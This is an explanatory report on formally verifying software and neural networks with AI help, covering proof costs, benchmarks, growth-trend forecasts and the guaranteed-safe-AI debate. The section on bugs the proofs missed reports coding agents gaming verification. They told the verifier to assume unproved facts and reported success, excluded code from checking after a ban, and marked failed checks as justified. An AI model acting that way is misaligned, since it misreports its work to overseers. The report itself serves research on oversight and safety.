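The specification is that for every n ≥ 0, sum ends up equal to n(n − 1)/2. For n = 4, for example, 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Bounded model checking can confirm this up to some fixed n. A proof for every n needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CONVER*, use the invariant sum = i(i − 1)/2. With the extra condition i ≤ n, the proof has three steps:

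1. At the start, i and sum are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds and the loop runs once more. The new sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i = i(i + 1)/2, which is what the formula gives for i + 1. Since i was less than n, i + 1 is at most n.
3. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n, so sum = n(n − 1)/2.

The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one each time and cannot go below zero.

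Checking an invariant takes a little algebra, but finding one can take insight. A wrong guess does no harm, because it fails the check. For example, sum = i²/2 is true at the start but fails in step 2, because i²/2 + i is not (i + 1)²/2. A guess can also be true but too weak to prove the specification, like sum ≥ 0.

The specification needs care too. If sum is a 32-bit number, it overflows once n exceeds 65,536. A tool that models the computer's arithmetic will then reject the program until someone restricts n or changes the program, and the user has to choose which.

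### Who writes the proof

In annotation-based verification, the user writes the specification and the invariants into the program. The tool turns steps like the three above into formulas, and an SMT solver tries to prove each one. The programming language Dafny works this way. So do Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and SPARK, a version of the language Ada.

Interactive theorem provers, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), take more work because the user also writes the steps of the proof, for example "use induction on n". After each step, the prover shows what remains to be proved. The argument can be as intricate as the program requires. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against a few rules of logic.

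Because of this check, the proof's author does not have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, adds that a checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

Annotation-based tools require users to trust more code, including the program that generates the formulas and usually the SMT solver. This code can have bugs. Donaldson describes how random testing exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. SMT solvers are also fragile, and renaming a variable can cause a timeout in a proof that used to succeed. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this problem grew with their code until it delayed releases.

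For larger programs, each function gets a contract, which specifies what must be true before the function runs, what will be true afterwards and which variables it may change. A tool checks the function against its contract once. After that, proofs about the rest of the program can use the contract and ignore the function's code. This keeps each proof small, but someone has to write the contracts.

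### The cost of seL4 and CompCert

The two best-known software proofs of the 2000s are for seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another, and CompCert, a C compiler. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code implements its specification. The CompCert proof shows that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In the table, the line counts come from Donaldson and the effort figures from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

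| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of verified code | 6,000 | 8,700 |
| Lines of proof | 32,000 | 165,000 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 5.3 | 19 |
| Person-years | about 3 | about 20 |
| Lines of code verified per person-year | about 2,000 | about 435 |

seL4's specialists each verified an average of about two lines of C per working day, but this rate is not directly comparable with CompCert's. The CompCert team wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language, and programs in that language are easier to reason about than C programs. The seL4 team spent about 9 of its 20 person-years on reusable tools and frameworks, and estimated that a second kernel would take about 6 person-years. Line counts also depend on what people include. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

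Proof effort may grow faster than the size of the specification. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle proofs, which suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. A specification ten times as long would then need a proof a hundred times as long.

Programs also change after verification. When the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted this problem in 1979, arguing that real programs change too often for verification to be worthwhile.

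By early 2026, AI could write programs far faster than people could verify them by hand. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. Nobody had proved the compiler correct, and doing so would take 50 person-years at CompCert's rate or 230 at seL4's.

### Benchmarks for AI-written proofs

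*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested nine language models by giving them formal specifications and asking for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires only that the result be a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two inputs. The model has to work out how to carry digits and prove that its method is right. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

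| Language | What the model writes besides the program | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Annotations | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | Annotations | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | Proof steps | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column has the figures that Bursuc and colleagues emphasise, but no single model achieved them. The gap between languages partly reflects how much of the proof the SMT solver finds by itself. Verus is harder than Dafny because its programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, which can overflow, and because models have had fewer examples of it to train on. The Lean results may understate what the models could do, because they were given the state of the proof only five times per task, while a person using Lean sees it constantly.

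On an easier benchmark of 782 programs, the model only has to add annotations to existing code. The best single model verified 68% of the programs in June 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and 89% about a year later (Claude Opus 4.1), which cut the failure rate by about two-thirds. Counting every program that at least one of several models verified, the later result was 96%.

Most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often when their solutions were longer. Success rates also fell on harder programs in a system built by Pirzada and colleagues, in which a language model proposes contracts and invariants and a model checker determines whether they hold. Depending on the language model, the system verified 82 to 96% of 45 simple C programs, but only two or three of six programs that read security certificates.

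The models tested in the vericoding benchmark are now more than a year old, so these percentages are a baseline rather than a current limit. Donaldson dates the largest change to late 2025, after the benchmark appeared, when Claude Opus 4.5 let him prove a sizeable theorem in Lean, a system he had never used.

### Millions of lines of proof

The scale of AI-written proofs grew quickly in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, so mathematicians can easily confirm that Claude proved the right statement, but few programs have a specification that short.

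Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which are small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

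The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or laptops use, and they cover only the parts of each library that the test programs run.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total about 900 times the length of the whole seL4 development, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Whichever figure is right, the length of a proof no longer indicates how much human work went into it, and it doesn't show how much the proof establishes either. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a proof that an image library never crashes could still hold if the library decoded every picture upside down.

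Other teams are working on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of how an entire Linux program behaves on an x86 processor, the type in most servers. Frontier models worked on the proof with guidance from human experts.

People still contribute ideas to some of the largest proofs. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 39,000 lines of Lean. Lean (2026) reports that Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but that new proof strategies needed human insight.

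### How much human time AI saves

Few projects have compared the human effort needed for the same proof with and without AI. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts. Coding agents based on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and verified security software in SPARK, including encryption routines and the protocols that secure web and remote-login connections. A human supervisor gave high-level direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. The finished collection has 77,700 lines, including a 1,800-line component that a person had written. The verifier generated 49,280 statements to prove, and all were eventually proved.

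Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand, based on one component, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision, which gives a factor of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and an experienced developer would probably have been faster.

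Two other estimates of how much effort AI saves differ widely. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that a 7,800-line proof about the compiler CertiRocq took about 96 hours with AI, while a comparable one had taken several months by hand. Theorem's *lf-lean* claims a 350-fold speed-up for verified translations from Rocq to Lean. People wrote one generator that produces the specification for every translation, so the human effort hardly grew with the number of tasks. A project in which people must write a separate specification for each program would save less.

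Most of Philipp's proofs also establish relatively little. Those for the post-quantum encryption schemes and the communication protocols rule out run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, but don't show that the code computes the right result. The agents did prove this for some components, including the encryption standard AES.

### Bugs that the proofs missed

The agents' code for SSH, the remote-login protocol, contained a serious error even though the verifier had accepted every proof. SSH computes each encryption key from four values in a fixed order, and the code swapped two of them. The proofs covered only run-time errors, and the swap caused none. The opening exchange between the two computers still worked because it doesn't use these keys. The error showed up when OpenSSH, an independent implementation, could not exchange the first encrypted message with the agents'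 code. A test of the code against itself would have passed, because both sides would have computed the same wrong keys.

FrodoKEM had a similar error. One routine always stored two bits of the message in each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Official test data for the larger versions revealed the mistake. This kind of proof also doesn't cover risks such as timing leaks. An encryption routine can give the right answer and still reveal a secret through how long it takes, so Philipp tested for that separately.

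The agents also evaded the checks. When one could not prove part of an encryption scheme, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agents excluded code from verification. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded, so an automatic ban would not have worked and a person had to review each exclusion. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, saw another agent mark failed checks as justified when it could not prove them.

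An unreliable prover is therefore safe only if it can't change what has to be proved. Bursuc and colleagues stopped their models from editing the specification and rejected solutions that used commands for skipping a proof. These safeguards are simple when people have fixed the specification in advance, but harder to apply when the agent also writes it, as it did in most of Philipp's project.

Even a good specification covers only part of what runs on the computer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The proof did not cover the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and the tests exposed a memory error there.

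### Specifications as the bottleneck

As proofs take less effort to produce, more of the remaining human work goes into deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Philipp reaches the same conclusion.

Some properties take more work to specify than others. "The program never crashes" applies to almost any program, which is partly why Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries. A translated program can use the original as its specification. For cryptography, mathematicians have already defined what many functions should compute. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) takes its targets from existing libraries of formal definitions. None of these shortcuts is enough for a new program with its own purpose, such as software that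 decides which of an agent's actions need human approval.

AI can help write and review specifications, but no kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a language model on judging whether formal statements in Lean matched their informal versions. The model was right about 84% of the time and missed about one in eight of the mismatches. On graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 of 143 as wrong, but only 40 of those 78 were wrong. The statements were mathematical, so the error rate for software specifications could be higher or lower.

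Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to check their translated specifications, but it missed some errors. When people inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. At that rate, almost a quarter of the successes proved something different from what the original tasks were meant to require.

Independent checks can reduce this risk. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that verifiers can read, which would have exposed the swapped values in the SSH code. He also suggests having several agents independently write implementations and tests based on the same standard, so that one agent's misreading doesn't affect all of them. Both ideas depend on a standard that already specifies precisely what the software should do.

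### Software around a model

Formal verification is well suited to the sandbox and operating system around a frontier model, because their requirements are precise. The original 2009 seL4 proof did not cover isolation between programs, but researchers later proved that the kernel stops programs from changing (2011) and reading (2013) each other's data without permission. If proofs took less work, researchers could extend such results to larger systems.

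Donaldson's Keystone project aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. This software handles requests from many customers on the same processors, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. It also has an unusually clear specification, because a known formula defines a transformer's next-token calculation in terms of its weights and the preceding tokens. In practice, serving software rearranges that calculation to save time and memory, for example by reusing results when two prompts start with the same text. The proof must show that these shortcuts do not change the result, and it must also account for rounding.

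Serving software changes often, so the effort of maintaining a proof matters as much as the effort of writing it. Donaldson points to growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after a program changes. If this works for large systems, the objection of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis would be much weaker.

A proof of this kind would show that the software computes what the weights specify, but not that the result is safe.

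### Why the weights remain hard

Programmers usually have reasons for believing that their code works, and a proof spells them out. Donaldson suspects that language models are good at proofs because writing one is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard problem. Training produces a neural network's weights without any reasons to believe they work, so verifiers have to calculate what the network can do. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, because even a clever language model can't shrink a system's state space.

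Guessing and checking could in principle still apply to weights. A language model could propose an explanation of what each part of a network does, or a box of possible values for each layer, just as it proposes a loop invariant. A wrong proposal would again do no harm. But a verifier would still have to link the boxes from layer to layer, which researchers have not yet managed even for GPT-2 small. Better guesses help only if the weights allow boxes that are both large enough to link and small enough to rule out bad outputs.

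A proof about the whole model would also need a specification of harmful output, and making proofs easier to write doesn't provide one. AI may help more indirectly, by making new verification algorithms easier to try out. Vibecheck, the neural network verifier that Claude wrote, is an early example.

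## Extending the growth curves to frontier AI

A growth rate fitted to the largest networks that researchers have given to verifiers can be extended to estimate when those networks will reach the size of a frontier model. The estimated date depends mostly on which years the fit includes.

### Three dates from one series

The ACAS Xu networks of 2017 had about 13,000 parameters, and VGGNet16, which joined the competition in 2022, has 138 million. That is about 10,600 times as many, and 10,600^(1/5) ≈ 6.4, so the largest network grew 6.4-fold a year. One trillion parameters is about 7,200 times the size of VGGNet16. At the same rate, getting there takes

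ln(7,200) / ln(6.4) ≈ 4.8 years

which points to late 2026.

But VGGNet16 was still the largest network in 2026. Spread over nine years instead of five, the same 10,600-fold increase is 10,600^(1/9) ≈ 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, growing by the remaining factor of 7,200 would take 8.6 years from 2026, until about 2035. There has been no growth since 2022, and if that continues, the gap will never close.

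One series can give three answers because it grew in jumps. The sizes for 2020 to 2022 come from Brix and colleagues.

| Period | Largest network | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 13,000 to 855,600 | 4.0-fold |
| 2020–2021 | 855,600 to 42 million | 49-fold |
| 2021–2022 | 42 million to 138 million | 3.3-fold |
| 2022–2026 | 138 million throughout | none |

Starting from the first competition in 2020 would give a fourth estimate, with networks growing 12.7-fold a year and reaching a trillion parameters by mid-2025. A 2022 forecast using the 6.4-fold rate would have predicted a network of about 230 billion parameters in the 2026 competition, roughly 1,700 times the actual size.

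### What the series measures

VGGNet16 is in the series because Stanley Bak proposed it. According to Ladner and colleagues, he wanted to scale up the networks under analysis, and this one was well studied. If he had picked ResNet-50, an equally familiar image classifier with about 26 million parameters, it would not have set a record.

The property being checked also changed as the networks grew. Many ACAS Xu specifications cover wide ranges of flight situations, while those for VGGNet16 cover slight changes to single photographs. A line drawn through the two network sizes therefore connects results on different tasks, and checking a requirement on everything a language model may write would be a third task.

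The leading teams switched to graphics processors between 2020 and 2022, a gain they can make only once, so the steep years of the growth curve overstate lasting progress. The competition's hardware has barely changed since, and entrants in 2026 could choose between the same two graphics processors as in 2022. The flat years therefore probably understate what a rich developer could attempt.

A developer with thousands of newer processors could get another one-off jump. Later gains would depend on slower improvements in hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would compound to about 54-fold over ten years. A 54-fold speed-up would let a branch-and-bound search that needs its full tree handle fewer than six more undecided ReLUs in the same time.

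### Transformers with thousands of varying inputs

A more relevant measure is the size of a transformer in which thousands of inputs vary. The competition has only one data point for this, a pair of vision transformers from 2023 with up to 76,000 parameters. Nobody has since added a larger transformer of this kind.

These sizes are better evidence of what the tools can handle than VGGNet16's size is, because the proposers chose them with the difficulty of verification in mind. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team kept the transformers to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and that the team replaced the normalisation used in language models with a kind that, after training, only scales and shifts each value by fixed amounts. The resulting models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and even the best verifier could not solve all the verification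 problems set for them.

A trillion parameters is 13 million times the size of the larger transformer. At the growth rates from the other series, verification would reach that size in 2035 (6.4-fold a year) or 2042 (2.8-fold a year), but nothing in the transformer record supports either rate. The proofs about GPT-2 small cover only parts of that model, so they don't add a data point.

### A moving target

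Frontier models have passed a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion for the company's new open model. Kimi K2, from July 2025, had about 1 trillion, so Moonshot's largest model grew 2.8-fold in a year, which matches the verifiers' average annual growth over nine years. However, one year's growth doesn't establish a trend, and frontier models have sometimes shrunk. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, both fewer than GPT-4. The GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

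All sizes given for the leading closed models are estimates, because the developers don't disclose the actual figures. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it stores, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Li fitted this relationship to 89 open models and used it to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

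*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found two problems. The scoring rule gave small models scores that were too high, which inflated the size estimates for large ones, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. But at 2.8-fold annual growth, this sixfold disagreement moves the date by only 1.8 years, far less than the choice of growth rate does.

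Training compute has grown more steadily. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, it grew about 625-fold over the four years in which the largest network in the verification competition stayed the same. A common rule of thumb is to divide extra compute equally between a larger model and more training data. Under this rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year.

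If the largest network in the verification record grows by a factor g each year and frontier models grow by a factor h, the record catches up after

t = ln(frontier size / record size) / ln(g/h)

years, provided g is larger than h. Kimi K3 is about 20,000 times the size of VGGNet16. The table gives the year in which the two would meet, starting from 2026.

| Growth of the verification record | Frontier stays at 2.8 trillion | Frontier grows 2.2-fold a year | Frontier grows 2.8-fold a year |
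|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4-fold a year | 2031 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2.8-fold a year | 2036 | 2070 | never |
| none | never | never | never |

Frontier compute may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and may reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If compute then grew 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the date in the table would move from 2070 to 2051. The date is this sensitive to a modest change in one assumption because the two curves grow at such similar rates.

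Developers could also use part of their growing compute for verification. If that share stays fixed, the compute for verification grows 5-fold a year while the model grows 2.2-fold, so verification can keep up as long as its running time grows no faster than the square of model size. Bound propagation alone can meet that condition. For a simple network with d layers of width w, tracing linear bounds back from every layer takes about d²w³ steps and the network has dw² parameters, so with d fixed, the steps grow as the number of parameters to the power 1.5. Computing some bounds for a very large model may therefore become feasible, but on current evidence they would be too loose to prove anything useful.

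### How far off such forecasts can be

Extending a technology trend often works reasonably well over short periods. In 2016 J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the practice on 53 technologies by using earlier data to predict later data. They modelled progress as a constant average rate plus random yearly shocks. If σ is the typical size of a shock on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, the typical error after τ years is

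σ · √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the average rate. The τ²/m term is larger when the forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past.

For the largest verified-network sizes from 2017 to 2026, m is 9 and σ is about 1.27, if the growth between 2017 and 2020 is spread evenly. The typical error ten years ahead is about 5.8 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly 340 in either direction. The central forecast for 2036 is 4 trillion parameters, with a range from 12 billion to 1,400 trillion. Even this range is too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond mostly used the cost of comparable products, while the task in the verification series changes from year to year.

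The state counts of early model checkers grew by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ between 1990 and 1991, but that growth did not predict that every competing tool would fail on a circuit with 61 latches in 2007.

Speed-ups on fixed problems are a better guide because the task stays the same. The thousandfold gain of integer programming solvers over twenty years is 1.4-fold a year, including gains from hardware. The 1,500-fold gain on the slower ACAS Xu problems over nine years is about 2.25-fold a year. Ten more years at the ACAS Xu rate would bring another 3,400-fold speed-up. If running time grows with the square of network size, the tools could then handle networks 58 times larger, or about 8 billion parameters for one like VGGNet16. If they must search a full tree, which doubles in size with each undecided ReLU, they could handle about 12 more undecided ReLUs. Neither gain would be nearly enough to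 verify a model the size of Kimi K3.

### Component by component

The growth in network size is relevant only to the neural parts of an AI system. For the other parts, the records of model checkers and of the human effort behind proofs are better guides.

| Component | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Trend undercuts it | Trend undercuts it |
| Single layers | Supports narrow claims about small input regions | Too little data for wider regions |
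| Guard classifiers | Supports small ones | Undercuts guards that are language models |
| Inference software | Supports separation between customers | Supports larger parts, with rounding uncertain |
| Operating system and sandbox | Supports a small sandbox | Undercuts all of Linux |
| Chip design | Supports individual blocks | Has little bearing on whole chips |
| AI-written code | Supports standard safety properties | Has little bearing on code without a specification |

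**Full weights.** The only favourable dates in the table of meeting years depend on growth that stopped in 2022, and they treat an image classifier as comparable to a language model. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because a small router picks a few sub-networks, or "experts", in each layer. Taking 104 billion as the target moves the 2036 date to 2032. But a proof about many prompts has to allow for every expert that any of them could activate, and the router's abrupt choices are hard to enclose between straight lines. There is also still no specification of harmful output.

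Kimi K3's 93 layers average 30 billion parameters each, about 220 times the size of VGGNet16. If the largest verified network grew 2.8-fold a year, it would reach the size of one such layer by 2031. The GPT-2 experiments are more encouraging than this calculation, because a proof that starts at a layer's own input avoids the looseness in the bounds that builds up across layers. But such a proof wouldn't show which prompts produce layer inputs inside the box it covers.

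**Guard classifiers.** Ladner and colleagues report that safeNLP's proposers suggest using verified networks to screen inputs before they reach a larger system. Verifiers can already settle all the problems about these small classifiers, so speed is no longer the obstacle. But most of the properties were false, even though the proposers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside the same kind of boxes. Better training could soon increase the number of proofs. Many guards in use are far larger, though. One version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and is itself a language model, so verifying it faces the same obstacles as verifying the full weights.

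**Inference software.** Inference software treats the weights as data. A proof that one customer's request can't read another's memory can hold for any values of the weights, so it need not get longer when a model grows from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, so this kind of result is plausible within five years. Proving that optimised code gives the right numbers is harder, because software verifiers still handle rounding poorly in complete networks and because developers rewrite the code for each new generation of chips.

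**Operating system and sandbox.** Amazon's open-source Firecracker, which isolates workloads in small virtual machines, had about 50,000 lines of Rust when its developers described it in 2020. At seL4's rate, verifying that much code would take about 115 person-years. If AI agents cut the human time by a factor of 20 to 40, as Philipp estimated for one encryption scheme, it would take three to six person-years. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, so verifying it would take about 92,000 person-years by hand, or 2,300 to 4,600 with the same saving. These figures are rough, and Philipp's agents mostly proved weaker properties than the seL4 team did. Even so, the figures suggest that developers should minimize the code they need to trust. Firecracker runs on Linux, so a proof about it would have to assume that parts of Linux work correctly.

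**Chip design.** Engineers already verify multipliers and dividers, and new AI chips contain many copies of such units. The automatic tools have improved only slowly since 2020. Verifying a whole chip depends more on people, or now AI agents, finding good ways to divide the proof, and there is no record of how fast they are getting better at this.

The trend gives the most support for verifying AI-written code. Claude's no-crash proofs show that standard safety properties can already be proved for some real code, and no single proof has to grow to the size of a frontier model. Someone still has to specify what a program with a new purpose should do.

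### If AI speeds up verification research

The trend for software proofs already includes AI's help, so adding a further AI speed-up could count the same gain twice, but AI has only begun to contribute to neural network verifiers.

Suppose AI makes verification research run three times as fast. At 2.8-fold annual growth and with the frontier fixed at 2.8 trillion parameters, the wait would fall from 9.6 years to 3.2, and the date would move from 2036 to 2029. But AI would probably speed up frontier model development too. If both ran three times as fast, the 2070 date would become 2041. Tripling the pace would make no difference if verifiers aren't progressing at all on large transformers.

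Vibecheck is the best evidence so far of what AI can do here. It nearly matched the winning verifier, mostly by combining published techniques. These gains may run out once AI has used the existing ideas.

Going further would take a new idea, such as bounds that stay tight across dozens of attention layers, or a way to train verifiable language models without losing much of their ability. AI agents can try many more ideas than human researchers can, so a breakthrough could come suddenly, and growth curves can't predict when. Early signs would appear on small models well before frontier ones. One would be a verifier that solves nearly all of the competition's vision transformer problems and then does the same for a model a hundred times larger. Another would be a chain of proofs covering all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with boxes wide enough to contain real changes of wording.

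## What proponents and sceptics have predicted

Experts can consider ideas that haven't yet affected any growth curve, but their predictions are hard to score. Most predictions about verifying AI have no date, and many of the people who make them build, fund or sell tools for checking software.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. They reasoned that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. In their plan, powerful programs would carry proofs that they obey certain rules, and chips would not run programs that lacked such proofs. Because they did not expect to verify large neural networks directly, they proposed that AI tools extract the algorithms a network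 had learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

Both men then joined fifteen other researchers to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

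Suppose an AI plans when to open and shut the gates of a dam, and the water behind it is 100 cm below the top. In the world model, the water rises by at most 10 cm an hour when the gates are shut, and the specification is that it never reaches the top. If the AI proposes to shut the gates for 6 hours, the water can rise by at most 60 cm, so the verifier accepts the plan. It rejects a plan to shut them for 12 hours. The check doesn't depend on how the AI chose either plan. But if a storm raises the water by 20 cm an hour, the dam overflows during the accepted plan, even though the proof was valid.

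Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide.

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | People judge safety by intuition | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
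| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proof of a sound limit on failure, short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough at level 8 or above, where it can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. A sound proof that an image classifier is locally robust reaches level 9 for the verifier but only about level 3 for the specification, and a better verifier can't make up for a weak specification or world model.

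### A programme that changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to test this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. As ARIA originally described it, the programme would build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build a language and platform for models and proofs, another would train AI to help write them, and the third would use an autonomous AI system protected by a gatekeeper in a critical physical setting.

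ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in late 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills without the programme's help. Before the cancellation, he had thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected for the next phase of funding.

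In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million, almost a third of its original budget, from machine learning to the toolkit for models and proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027.

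Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which would protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a US defence research programme, is a precedent. Its verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

AI has improved faster than the original plan assumed, and governments have been slower to agree. The new plan starts with software, where researchers have had the most success with proofs. Ammann still hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices, but lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

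### The model, its outputs or its surroundings

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million Python developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers promise too much. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Any two of these can fail to match, and a conventional proof shows only that the implementation meets the specification.

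His first objection is that even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than existing tools can usefully verify. The experiments on GPT-2 small, which has far fewer parameters, support this objection.

He also argues that proofs become irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This goes too far, because although rounding can invalidate a proof, it rarely invalidated the counterexamples that Manino and colleagues re-ran in real code.

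The objection about weights applies to plans to verify a frontier model itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to remain a black box. A verifier can check the reservoir schedule without reading the model's weights. This works when the output is something a tool can analyse, such as a schedule or a program. It helps much less with medical advice, because the effects depend on what the reader does next.

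Omohundro also focuses on an AI's surroundings. In a 2024 debate with the critic Andrew Dickson, he said he wanted to protect infrastructure from AI attacks by proving that software, hardware and cryptography have no exploitable flaws. An AI could still act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that a hostile AI hiding on its own hardware could be a huge problem.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but argues that it can't replace other safety work. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming conventional software at the tasks it does best. He also doubts that developers can avoid the risks of agents by building only tools that answer questions. A user can turn such a tool into an agent by writing a short loop that requests the best next action, carries it out and repeats.

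A verified shield around that loop could still block any actions that someone had specified in advance.

### Whether anyone can write the world model

Dickson argued mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most worrying AI threats involve the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of the landing software, but those proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cited attributed only about a fifth of the failure risk to software.

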